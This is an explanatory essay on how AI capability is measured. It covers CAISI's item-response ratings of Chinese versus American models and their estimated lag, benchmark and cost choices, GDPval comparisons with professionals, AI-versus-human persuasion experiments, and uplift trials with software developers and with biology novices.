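For tasks that involve tools and many steps, CAISI ran every model in the same simple harness with the same budget of weighted tokens, 500,000 for SWE-Bench Verified and a million for PortBench and the cyber tasks. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), a later report on another Chinese model, gives the weights. Output tokens count in full, unique input tokens count 23%, and total input, including repeats, counts 2%. An agent that writes 100,000 tokens and rereads 200,000 unique tokens until its total input reaches 5 million has therefore used 246,000 weighted tokens. The weights resemble OpenAI's prices for GPT-5.4 mini,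 where new input costs 17% as much as output and repeated input costs under 2%.

A badly configured host can ruin an open model's score, so CAISI ran V4 Pro on cloud processors with DeepSeek's recommended settings and checked that it could reproduce DeepSeek's own GPQA-Diamond result. This check would have caught a badly served model, but it is weaker evidence that V4 Pro worked properly in the shared harness, because GPQA-Diamond is multiple-choice while the cyber and software tasks require long sequences of actions.

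### A contest between a model and a task

V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on four benchmarks and loses on five, so the table doesn't show which model is stronger overall. CAISI's December 2025 comparison of Kimi K2 Thinking with older American models had the same problem, because it gave no overall rating. Kimi scored 40.0% to GPT-5's 73.5% on Cybench, a set of hacking challenges, but 93.1% to GPT-5's 91.8% on a mathematics test.

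For V4 Pro, CAISI combined the results with an approach based on item response theory, which psychologists developed for exams. It used the version with one parameter per task:

p = σ(θ − δ), where σ(x) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−x))

Here p is the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty δ. This is the Bradley–Terry formula with a task in place of the second player. Solving the task counts as a win for the model, and p is one half when θ equals δ.

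If two models attempt the same tasks, the one that solves more of them gets the higher rating, regardless of which ones it solves, unless the evaluator weights the tasks. Task difficulties matter when models have attempted different tasks. A model from 2024 may never have been tested on PortBench, but it shares older benchmarks with models that have, and the fit uses results on those benchmarks to put all the models on one scale.

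On that scale, as with Elo ratings, a 400-point lead multiplies the odds of success by ten. GPT-5.5 leads V4 Pro by 460 points, so its odds are 10^(460/400), or about 14, times as good. GPT-5.5 should therefore succeed about 93% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, and 61% of the time on a task that V4 Pro solves one time in ten.

GPT-5.5's lead of only 81% to 74% on SWE-Bench Verified is consistent with a large gap in ability, because a benchmark mixes tasks of different difficulty. If half the tasks are trivial for both models and the rest are too hard for both, each model scores 50% however far apart their abilities are.

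Under the formula, a model with a lower rating should have a lower chance of success on every task, so V4 Pro should trail Opus 4.6 on all nine benchmarks, apart from random error. It leads on four, but only by small margins, and some of those leads may be luck. Still, V4 Pro is probably better at mathematics than its rating suggests and worse at cyber tasks. CAISI says it chose the one-parameter version for its simplicity and strong predictive performance. A version with separate ratings for each domain would have shown V4 Pro's uneven performance, but the result would have been harder to summarize.

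### How a rating becomes "eight months behind"

To estimate from the ratings how many months Chinese models trailed American ones, CAISI plotted 35 models by release date and rating and drew a straight trend line through each country's leading models. In the later report, CAISI defines a leading model as one rated higher than every earlier model from the same country. The horizontal distance between the lines shows that Chinese models took roughly eight months to reach a level that American models had already reached. V4 Pro fits this pattern, since it performed about as well as GPT-5, which was then about eight months old.

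If GPT-5 is also rated about 800, the leading American model gained 460 points in the eight and a half months between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, or roughly 54 points a month. At that rate, V4 Pro's 28-point margin of error changes the figure by only about two weeks either way. Random error in the rating is therefore a small part of the uncertainty, and the choice of benchmarks is probably a much larger part.

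The same number of months can also represent very different amounts of progress. Opus 4.6 came out in February 2026 with a rating of 999, and GPT-5.5 followed in April with 1260. If V4 Pro had scored 199 points higher, it would have matched Opus 4.6, which was about two and a half months old, and its lag would have shrunk by about six months. Closing the remaining two and a half months would have taken another 261 points.

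### DeepSeek's benchmarks and CAISI's

In DeepSeek's own technical report, by contrast, V4 Pro looked about level with Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were roughly two months old, on the benchmarks DeepSeek chose. Both comparisons can be accurate because they cover different tasks. CAISI found the model weakest on three benchmarks that DeepSeek hadn't reported: CTF-Archive-Diamond, PortBench and the semi-private ARC-AGI-2 tasks. V4 Pro trails Opus 4.6 by 14 to 17 points on each of these, and by at most five points on the other six.

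DeepSeek may have left out tests on which its model did badly, or it may have tuned the model to well-known public tests. The second explanation has some independent support. *How far behind are open models* compared public benchmarks with a separate group of private ones and found that the public ones understated the gap between open and closed models by almost a factor of two. It also warned that faulty hosting may exaggerate the gap on private benchmarks, because these often run on outside hosts. CAISI's hosting check makes such exaggeration less likely for V4 Pro.

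Secrecy can't be the whole explanation, because V4 Pro scored lowest on CTF-Archive, which CAISI describes as a public benchmark. But CAISI ran only a subset of the 285 challenges and used the item response model to estimate the rest. The 32% score is therefore partly a prediction from the same kind of model that produces the overall rating, so it can't serve as an independent check on that rating.

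Because PortBench's tasks are private, outsiders can't check them for mistakes or see whether they suit some models better than others. CAISI plans to publish a detailed description but has good reason to keep the tasks private. A sensible compromise would be to let a few independent researchers inspect them in confidence.

CAISI's weighting is also debatable. It weighted the five domains equally, and the benchmarks equally within each domain. The three benchmarks, out of nine, on which V4 Pro did worst therefore carry half the weight: 20% for the cyber test, 20% for abstract reasoning and 10% for PortBench. If all nine benchmarks were weighted equally, those three would carry a third of the weight, and the lag would probably be shorter. But mathematics would then count three times as much as cyber, only because CAISI included three mathematics tests.

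*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* points out that equal weights don't give tests equal influence either, because saturated tests contribute little. The information in one attempt is proportional to p(1 − p), where p is the model's chance of solving the task. This is about six times as large for a task that a model solves half the time as for one that it solves 96% of the time. V4 Pro's strong mathematics results therefore raise its rating less than their 20% weight suggests. CAISI doesn't defend its equal weights at length. They are a reasonable default for an agency that has to fix its method before seeing the results, but a government mainly worried about hacking would have reason to choose different ones.

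### Cheaper than what?

The choice of reference model affects the cost comparison even more than the capability comparison. GPT-5.4 mini was the only American model that passed CAISI's filter for performance and price. The difference between its rating of 749 and V4 Pro's 800 is within the margins of error. V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, depending on the benchmark.

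Filtering by price removes the models that V4 Pro would beat most clearly on price. CAISI wanted to find the toughest American competitor, which is useful for a customer who already knows about both models. The British AI Security Institute (AISI) instead chose its reference by performance. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* matched V4 Pro with Opus 4.5 on short cyber tasks. On tasks that both models solved every time, Opus cost $12.50 per task, about 45 times V4 Pro's $0.28.

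| | CAISI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Reference for V4 Pro | GPT-5.4 mini | Opus 4.5 |
| How the evaluator chose it | Similar performance and a competitive price | Similar performance on cyber tasks |
| Tasks | 7 benchmarks | Cyber tasks |
| V4 Pro's cost | 53% lower to 41% higher | About 98% lower |

Neither comparison includes the cost of failures, because both institutes counted only tasks that both models solved. This could make a cheap model look more economical than it is if it often uses tokens on tasks it doesn't finish. CAISI also had to leave out two of its nine benchmarks. Its method couldn't handle PortBench's partial scores, and technical problems made GPT-5.4 mini's ARC-AGI-2 results unusable.

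### Several lags for one model

The Chinese company Z.ai released its open model GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026, and several evaluators then estimated how far behind it was. CAISI found it similar to GPT-5.2 overall and to Opus 4.6 on cyber tasks. AISI tested it on 70 short cyber tasks and on "ranges", simulated computer networks that a model must break into step by step. *How far behind is open-source AI?*, by the private analyst yaroslavvb (2026), used the Intelligence Index, which the company Artificial Analysis compiles from several difficult benchmarks.

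| Evaluator | Tasks | Closed models at a similar level | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | 15 benchmarks in four domains | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| CAISI | Cyber benchmarks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| AISI | 70 short cyber tasks | Opus 4.6, GPT-5.3-Codex | 4 months |
| AISI | Simulated network attacks | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |
| yaroslavvb | Artificial Analysis index | GPT-5.4 | 3.4 months |

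The two institutes agree closely about cyber skills on short tasks, but GLM-5.2 did worse when it had to sustain an attack. AISI's main range, "The Last Ones", has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI treats the range result as weaker evidence because it has only a few ranges and can't tell whether a model stalls because it lacks hacking skill or because it loses track of a long plan.

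AISI's headline estimate is that the two open models are four to seven months behind the frontier, but one of its own results falls outside that range. V4 Pro was five months behind on the short tasks. On The Last Ones, however, it did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not at the cyber frontier even when it was released, so V4 Pro's lag there must have been longer than seven months. AISI also says it didn't try to get the best possible performance from the open models, which makes its estimates of the lag slightly too long.

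The estimated lag of Chinese models fell from eight months with V4 Pro to six with GLM-5.2, but part of that improvement may come from a change of tests. CAISI didn't use ARC-AGI-2, on which V4 Pro had done badly, to rate GLM-5.2. On PortBench, GLM-5.2 scored 41.7%, below V4 Pro's 43.8%, and the result didn't support Z.ai's claim that GLM-5.2 was between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 in coding.

The reference models in that report also differed from the ones customers use. CAISI switched off the outer safeguards of the strongest American models so that they wouldn't refuse cyber tasks. That is the right choice for measuring capability, but someone who gives the commercial versions the same tasks could see a smaller gap.

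### What counts as catching up

In May 2026, Epoch AI estimated that open models had trailed closed ones by four months on average since January. Unlike CAISI, it groups models by openness rather than country, so a closed Chinese model counts among the leaders and an open American one among the followers. Because the best open models are mostly Chinese, the two comparisons differ more in method than in categories.

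For each day, Epoch AI takes the best open model and finds the latest date on which the best model overall was not significantly better. It resamples the benchmark scores many times and counts an open model as having caught up with an older leader if the open model comes out ahead in at least 5% of the resamples. This rule is lenient, and the average lag grows to six months if Epoch AI instead requires the open model to have a higher estimated score.

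The choice of rule can make a large difference to the measured lag. Kimi K2.6, an open model released in April 2026, scored 151.6 on Epoch AI's index, above GPT-5's 150.0 but below the 153.5 of Gemini 3 Pro, a closed model released five months earlier. By the stricter rule, Kimi was at least five months behind. But Gemini's margin of error extends down to 150.8, so Kimi may well count as level with it under the lenient rule. Noisier scores make the lag look shorter under that rule, because they make it harder to show that the leader is better.

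The gap in points can give a different impression. Epoch AI found an average gap of 8 points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which came out more than eight months apart. Descriptions of the same data can therefore include figures of four, six and eight months without anyone having made a mistake.

The measured lag also depends on timing, because it grows each day until a better open model is released, and then falls. Epoch AI averages over this cycle, whereas an institute that tests a strong new model measures the lag near its lowest point.

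None of these catch-up measures changes when the leading model jumps ahead. GLM-5.2 scored 51 on the index that yaroslavvb used, and Claude Fable 5 had already reached 60. If Fable 5 had scored 80, GLM-5.2 would still have been 3.4 months behind. The measured lag would grow only later, if open models took unusually long to match the higher score. Epoch AI says its estimate of the lag may be too short because developers don't always release their most capable models.

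### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

The disagreement was sharper over Moonshot AI's next model, Kimi K3, in July 2026. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S. to couple of weeks*, the model beat Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 on the Artificial Analysis index and trailed only the very recent Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, concluded that China had caught up.

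A week after Kimi K3's release, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) reported that the model scored 32% on ExploitBench, a set of 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in Chrome. The leading American models averaged 76.2%, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. They reached the most serious outcome, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 never did. Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, which Kimi K3 had beaten on the general index, had scored 38% and 41% on ExploitBench in CAISI's report earlier that month.

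Kimi K3 was close to the leaders on a broad index and well behind them at writing exploits, and these two findings don't contradict each other. The joint assessment is narrow, and Kimi K3's cyber rating has a wide margin of error because it comes from ExploitBench alone. But UK AISI and CAISI found the same order on The Last Ones, where Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, GLM-5.2 step 11 and the best American models step 28.5. Kimi K3 completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts. That one success may matter more to network defenders than the average, since an attacker can try again.

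Evaluators can disagree about the same skill in the same model. After Z.ai released GLM-5.3 in August, NIST put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to The Straits Times' *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say*. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives an October estimate of six to seven months, based on Epoch's own cyber index.

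Some analysts express the gap between Chinese and American models as a percentage instead of in months. Mint's *DeepSeek narrows AI gap with US rivals to just 3%* reports that in October Bloomberg Intelligence put the gap at only 3%, because DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 on the benchmark LiveBench and Anthropic's model scored 83.4. Such a percentage is very hard to interpret without knowing how difficult the remaining tasks are. For example, V4 Pro and GPT-5.5 both scored 96% on one of CAISI's mathematics tests, although they are 460 rating points apart.

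### What policymakers do with the number

These estimates have become part of the argument about slowing AI development. In *Why the US May Never Feel Comfortable Pacing*, Qian quotes Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who argues that democracies can slow down only by as much as their lead over China. When Qian asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, nobody had a clear answer.

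The measured lag is how long ago American models reached the level Chinese models have reached now. Amodei's argument depends instead on how long Chinese developers would take to close the remaining gap, which is what a policymaker considering a pause needs to know. The two are equal only if Chinese models improve as fast as American models did over the same stretch. Closing a 460-point gap would take eight and a half months at 54 points a month and eleven and a half months at 40.

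The pause itself could also change the pace. If Chinese developers learn partly by training on the outputs of American models, a practice called distillation, they would have less to learn from once those models stopped improving. Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind* reported in November 2026 that tighter controls on chips and distillation might widen the gap from between three and six months to about nine. That is a forecast, and several leading Chinese laboratories deny that distillation explains their progress.

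## Comparisons with people, and with people who lack AI

Evaluators can compare an AI system directly with people, which helps show whether it could replace them at a task. They can also run an uplift trial, which compares people working with and without AI to measure what the system adds. A comparison between models, such as a finding that one country's models trail another's by six months, doesn't show whether either country's models can do a person's job.

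An AI system can do worse than a person in a direct comparison and still be useful. Suppose a lawyer drafts a sound contract 80% of the time and an AI system does so 60% of the time. The lawyer might reach 90% by using the system to check her drafts for omissions.

### What makes a human baseline sound

A human baseline can be too low because the evaluators recruited the wrong people, paid them too little to care, or gave them too little time or inadequate tools. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting chemical and biological tests of AI models, therefore recommends that developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited and what resources they could use, or explain why there is no human baseline. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) checked three model reports from spring 2025 against the standard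 and found noticeable gaps. The reports came out before the standard, so the gaps show what developers left out before they had this list.

The number of people tested matters because adding questions can't make up for testing too few people. Suppose ten chemists average 60% on a test, with a standard deviation of 20 points. The 95% margin of error on their average is about 14 points, so a model that scores 70% may be no better than the average chemist. With 50 chemists, the margin would be just under 6 points.

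Evaluators have to choose which human score to use. If ten chemists average 60% and the best of them scores 90%, a model that scores 75% beats the average but not the best chemist. *STREAM* asks developers to justify their choice if they report neither the mean nor the same measure they use for the model.

Pay and time are harder to match. People who earn a flat fee have little reason to think hard about the last 50 of 200 questions, so evaluators often add a bonus for good results. An equal time limit can be unfair because a model may finish in two minutes what takes a person a day.

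The result also depends on what the evaluator counts. ARC Prize counts actions on ARC-AGI-3, the benchmark of video games without instructions. OpenAI quotes the foundation's Greg Kamradt as saying that GPT-6 Astra used actions more efficiently than the human baseline on 96% of levels, which he considered effectively human-level performance on the benchmark. This is good evidence of how few moves Astra needs to work out a game. A comparison by cost might well have favored people, because ARC Prize's runs with Astra were expensive.

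### Blind comparisons with professionals

The best-known comparison between AI and office workers is *GDPval*, which OpenAI released in September 2025. Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues (2025) recruited professionals from 44 occupations, with 14 years of experience on average, to turn their own past work into 1,320 tasks. In one task, a mechanical engineer must design a test bench and present it in slides. The average task takes a professional seven hours.

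For 220 of the tasks, other professionals in the same occupation compared unlabeled work by the AI and the human expert. Each model attempted each task three times, and each attempt received three verdicts, for a total of almost 2,000 verdicts per model. The best of the seven models, Claude Opus 4.1, won or tied 47.6% of its comparisons.

OpenAI's charts put parity with professionals at 50% wins or ties, which is too low because every tie counts in the model's favour. If two equally skilled people compete and 20% of their comparisons are ties, each wins 40% and so scores 60% by this measure. Claude scored 47.6%, so graders preferred the professional's work in 52.4% of comparisons. Claude was therefore behind, by a margin that depends on the share of ties.

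This objection matters much less for later models. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches GPT-5.4 Thinking and Pro combining coding, reasoning, and computer use* reports scores of 70.9% for GPT-5.2 and 83.0% for GPT-5.4. The latest published score against professionals is GPT-5.5's 84.9%, in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.5*, which also lists 80.3% for Claude Opus 4.7 and 67.3% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. GPT-5.5 lost only 15.1% of its comparisons, so it could have lost more often than it won only if about 70% or more were ties.

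The 95% margin on Claude's score would be about 2 points if all the verdicts were independent, and almost 7 points if each task provided only one independent verdict. The true margin is somewhere in between, because all nine verdicts on a task involve the same professional's work. A margin of that size doesn't cast serious doubt on a score of 84.9%, but it makes models with similar scores hard to tell apart.

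Another weakness is that the graders could sometimes guess which work came from a model. OpenAI's models used many dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself by name. Patwardhan and colleagues left these clues in because removing them would have meant altering the work. The graders' opinions of AI could therefore have biased their judgments for or against a model.

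Presentation probably helped the models. The Decoder's *OpenAI says top AI models are reaching expert territory* (2025) reports that Claude's win rate was 45% to 50% on spreadsheets, slides, PDFs and other formatted files, but only 14% on plain text. The Decoder suspects that layout and visual design swayed the graders, and AI judges show a similar bias towards formatted answers. However, Patwardhan and colleagues note that the plain-text tasks tend to come from different occupations, so some of the gap may reflect the kind of work. To separate the two effects, graders would need to see the same content with and without formatting. Good layout is also part of what clients pay for in work such as slides.

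The professionals agreed with each other on only 71% of verdicts. Their time is expensive, and grading one model takes about 2,000 hours because each comparison took over an hour. OpenAI therefore built an automated grader, which agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, but OpenAI doesn't consider it a full substitute for them.

Other evaluations use only AI graders. *Joules-to-GDP* (2026) used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite to compare AI work with professionals' work, and found that three AI judges agreed on 72.3% to 77.2% of verdicts, about as often as the human graders did. However, the AI judges' agreement could reflect a shared preference for bullet points. Artificial Analysis (2026) adapted the GDPval tasks to compare models with each other. Its GDPval-AA v2 rates GPT-6 Astra about 45 Elo points below GPT-5.6 Sol, so Sol should win about 56% of their contests. Despite the similar name,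 this rating doesn't show how either model would do against a professional.

OpenAI seems to have moved away from comparing its models with people. Its launch tables for GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 omit GDPval. In November, IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reported that the new Astra scored 6.2 points higher than its predecessor on an internal GDPval v2, but gave no score against people. If models now win or tie most comparisons with professionals, comparing them with earlier models detects progress better, though it doesn't show how close they are to replacing people.

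Even a perfect score on GDPval would be weak evidence that a model could do a whole job. Every task comes with complete instructions and files, and the model cannot ask questions. In real work, finding out what the client wants can take much of the effort. When Patwardhan and colleagues removed some context from the instructions, the models did worse. The tasks also exclude physical work, confidential personal data, specialised company software and dealing with colleagues.

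### AI against debaters and canvassers

Persuasion is a fairer test of interactive work because the AI and the human it is compared with both have to respond to another person. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments with 6,923 participants for *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, and took unusual care to find and prepare strong human opponents for the AI.

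In the experiments on political attitudes, participants rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat and then rated it again. The software randomly assigned them to an AI system or a human persuader without telling them which. A control group chatted with an AI about a non-political topic. The median persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Shift in attitude, compared with control | AI's lead |
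|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 points | 8.2 points |
| Best performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | 3 hours of practice | 7.2 points | 5.6 points |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | 7 days' notice | 6.9 points | 5.9 points |
| Elite debaters | 56 | 8 hours of paid research, 1.5 hours of practice | 8.3 points | 4.6 points |

The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the proposals they expected to argue best, and the top performer won £1,000. AI still beat them, but its lead was little more than half of what it was against random online workers. A study with only online workers would have correctly found that AI wins, but would have greatly exaggerated its lead.

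The researchers also estimated how persuasive each person was. The highest of the 318 estimates was 9.9 points, below the AI average of 13.9. The debaters' average is therefore unlikely to hide a few people who could beat the AI.

The researchers then invited 43 of the debaters back and gave them about eight hours with a coaching tool that let them practise against the AI, see which of their old conversations had worked, and read what the AI would have written at any point. The debaters then wrote longer messages and made more factual claims, but their persuasiveness rose by 1.0 point, which was not statistically significant. The AI in that experiment still beat them by 4.1 points.

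With human-length messages and human response times, the AI lost its lead over the coached debaters, with a difference of 0.0 points (95% interval −1.7 to +1.6). It normally wrote 294 words per message and replied in under a second, while the debaters wrote 54 words and took about 95 seconds. Whether AI outperforms people can therefore depend on the time allowed for the task.

Both results are fair, but they measure different things. The result with the slowed-down AI shows how well it argues per word, and the full-speed result shows what a campaign could do with it, since no campaign would slow it down. But the chat rules may have handicapped people in the full-speed contest, because they couldn't paste in prepared text or start typing while they waited for a reply, both of which they might do in a real campaign.

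Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI's advantage comes from how much information it gives. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the human and AI groups, the average number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness. This evidence is strong but indirect, because the speed limit also changed other things, such as how human the AI seemed. The number of accurate claims was a weaker predictor, and participants could hardly tell accurate claims from inaccurate ones, so winning this contest is evidence of persuasive ability but a poor guide to whose arguments are true.

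The fourth experiment measured donations, because people can change their attitudes on a survey without giving up any money. Participants talked with Claude Opus 4.6 or one of 18 canvassers from a firm that had raised £824,297 for Save the Children. They could then give the charity any part of a £1 bonus. Compared with the control group, the AI raised donations by 21.3 pence per person and the canvassers by 6.6 pence. Hackenburg and colleagues describe the AI as more than three times as effective. That ratio is uncertain because the interval for the canvassers is 1.5 to 11.6 pence, but the 14.7-pence difference is well established, with an interval of 11.3 to 18.1 pence.

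When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. The AI's effect was still 1.5 points larger than the humans'. The researchers found no lasting effect on donations from either the AI or the humans.

The contests also took place entirely in text and between strangers. Canvassers who usually meet people in person may be more persuasive face to face, and people trust a friend or family doctor in a way they had no reason to trust either side here. The results support the claim that AI can out-persuade skilled people in online chats, which are already a large part of political campaigning.

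### METR's trial with experienced developers

Direct comparisons can also suggest how much time AI might save, but only with extra assumptions. Patwardhan and colleagues considered a professional who tries a model first and does the work herself if the result isn't good enough. In the simplest case, with one attempt,

expected time = time to use and check the model + share of results rejected × time to do the task unaided

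If a task takes a professional seven hours, and they spend an hour checking the AI's result and reject half the results, the expected time is 1 + 0.5 × 7 = 4.5 hours, a saving of 36%. This assumes that the professional recognises bad work and doesn't lose more time trying to repair it. An uplift trial measures the saving directly.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes such a trial, which METR ran with 16 software developers. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix and features to add, in an open-source project they knew well. The researchers used a simulated coin toss to decide whether the developer could use AI on each of the 246 tasks. When AI was allowed, developers chose their own tools, and most used the code editor Cursor Pro with Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet. METR paid the developers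 $150 an hour.

The effect is

S = (average time with AI allowed ÷ average time with AI not allowed) − 1

A negative value means that AI saved time. METR estimated S at +19%, with a confidence interval from +2% to +39%, so the developers took longer when they could use AI. They had forecast a 24% saving, and after the trial they still believed that AI had saved them 20%. Economists had predicted a saving of 39%, and machine-learning experts had predicted 38%.

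Every developer worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between developers largely cancel. The developers also described the jobs before the coin toss, so AI couldn't inflate the result by changing what counted as output. In a study that counts lines of code, an AI tool can inflate the result by writing twice as many lines to do the same thing.

The estimate describes the effect of allowing developers to use AI, whether or not they used it on a particular task. It also comes from a narrow setting, in which the developers had worked on their projects for five years on average and the projects were large, with strict quality standards. Such developers have the least to gain from a tool that has less information about the code than they do. Becker and colleagues cite an earlier study in which developers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. The two findings are compatible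 because the tasks are very different.

The slowdown might be small, since the study had only 16 developers and the interval's lower limit is 2%. The evidence that the developers misjudged it is stronger, because the 20% saving they estimated is far outside the interval. Surveys of how much time programmers think AI saves them therefore deserve little trust.

### How METR lost its control group

METR began a larger trial in August 2025, with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. Ten of the developers had taken part in the earlier trial.

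| Trial | Developers | Change in time with AI allowed | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| February to June 2025 | 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| From August 2025, returning developers | 10 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| From August 2025, new developers | 47 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new estimates are savings, but both intervals include zero. Assuming the two trials are independent, the change from +19% to −18% is larger than random error would usually produce. This doesn't show that AI improved by that much, because the people and tasks in the trials may differ in ways that affect the result.

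METR (2026) considers its new data an unreliable measure of AI's effect, mainly because developers no longer wanted to work without AI. One developer compared doing so to walking across a city after getting used to taking an Uber. Some developers refused to take part, and 30% to 50% of those who did said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI.

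Holding back tasks can hide a large benefit even if the coin toss is fair. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time on four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it cuts the total from 20 hours to 16, a saving of 20%. If the developer submits only the six unaffected tasks and one of the others, AI cuts the total from 14 hours to 13, a saving of 7%. The trial correctly estimates the saving on the submitted tasks, but it was meant to estimate the saving on all the developer's work.

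METR therefore believes that its estimates probably understate the true saving. This is plausible, but it depends on developers knowing which tasks AI speeds up, and METR's earlier trial found that they misjudge this badly. Developers may also hold back a task because doing it with AI is more pleasant, even if it isn't faster. A developer from the earlier trial hesitated to return because they liked using AI. The refusals show that developers valued AI enough to give up paid work to keep it, but they are weaker evidence of how much time it saved.

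METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour. It thinks higher expectations of AI were the main reason for the refusals, and the lower pay probably contributed. The two trials differ in pay as well as in date and tools.

After the coin toss, some developers were also less likely to finish the tasks they had to do without AI, and one finished none of them. If they abandoned the longest tasks, the average time without AI would look too short, and AI would look less useful than it was. METR considers this problem less serious than the missing tasks, which limit the result to the work that developers submitted, but it can bias the comparison even for that work.

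AI agents also made time hard to measure. A developer can start an agent on one task and work on another while waiting. If the developer records the same hour under both tasks, work with AI appears to take longer than it does. Some developers said that AI changed the quality of their work or led them to choose different tasks, and time per task would not capture either effect.

METR is considering several remedies, each with a drawback. It could run shorter trials and pay more, so that developers would put up with a few days without AI. It could set the tasks itself, which would stop developers from choosing them but would make the work less realistic. Or it could assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing, which would remove the reason to hold back particular tasks. But even more developers might then refuse to take part, and the estimate would be less precise because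 differences in skill between developers would no longer cancel out.

Control groups can fail in other ways. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) warns of contamination, in which people in the control group obtain AI or copy from colleagues who have it, which shrinks the measured effect. People who know they lack AI may become discouraged, which makes AI look too useful, or may work harder to prove they don't need it, which has the opposite effect. If the AI group also gets a structured way of working that the control group lacks, nobody can tell which of the two helped.

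As AI becomes a normal part of work, "people without AI" may also stop being a useful reference. An employer whose staff all use AI doesn't need to know how they would manage without it. Comparing the newest tools with last year's would be more useful, and developers would probably be more willing to take part.

### A laboratory trial with 153 beginners

Researchers can maintain a control group without AI more easily if they control the building where participants work. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps beginners with laboratory work similar to that needed to make a virus from a known genetic sequence. Governments and AI companies worry about this skill because it could help someone make a biological weapon. AI models already outperform experts on some written biology tests, but those tests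 don't involve handling cells or equipment.

The trial ran for eight weeks in summer 2025, with 39 sessions of four hours. Hong and colleagues gave everyone four hours of training in using AI, then randomly assigned 77 people to use AI and the internet and 76 to use the internet alone. They supplied the laptops, blocked AI tools for the control group and kept the two groups in separate spaces. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from. Only four people in the control group reported using AI, and leaving them out didn't change the conclusions.

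The main measure was whether a participant completed a core sequence of three tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a virus. Four people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five without it (6.6%).

The results don't rule out that AI helped. One more success in the AI group would have made the two rates almost identical. The 95% interval for the ratio of the AI group's rate to the control group's runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so AI may have cut the success rate by about three quarters or more than doubled it. With five successes in the control group, 13 of the 77 people with AI would have had to succeed for the difference to be statistically significant by the researchers' test.

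Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming much higher success rates, 18.8% without AI and 40.4% with it. The tasks were far harder for beginners than the researchers and outside forecasters had expected. At the observed success rates, a trial of this size would have only about a 36% chance of detecting an effect that doubled the odds of success.

The individual tasks are more informative because more people completed some of them. The AI group did better on four of the five. The clearest difference was in growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded with AI and 55.3% without, just short of statistical significance. The difference was significant among people who attended nearly all the sessions, but the researchers made several such comparisons, so one significant result isn't strong evidence by itself.

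Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the results together, allowing for differences between tasks and between people. They estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62, and that the probability of any benefit is about 86%. They chose this analysis after the trial because so few people had finished, so it is weaker evidence than a planned analysis would be. It suggests that a very large average effect is unlikely and that a moderate benefit is more likely than none.

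People with AI also got further through the tasks, with higher completion rates at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. This may matter if someone has more than eight weeks, because a person who has reached a late step may eventually finish. But the result could also mean that AI helps beginners get started and is less useful at the difficult steps.

The beginners may have benefited less because they lacked skill at using AI. The models often gave wrong answers about which DNA and materials to use, and a beginner may not notice such mistakes. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, probably because handling cells is easier to learn by watching someone. In the AI group, 40% never uploaded a picture to the AI. But people who used AI more did no better at growing cells, so more use alone might not have helped.

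The result applies only to the models available that summer. Most of the trial used models such as Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and OpenAI's o3, and participants got GPT-5 only in the last few weeks. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their figures as a worst-case estimate of the risk, because later models make fewer mistakes and users are becoming more skilled. They gave the beginners a fully equipped laboratory and divided the work into separate tasks, so the trial did not test how hard it is to find materials or organise the whole project.

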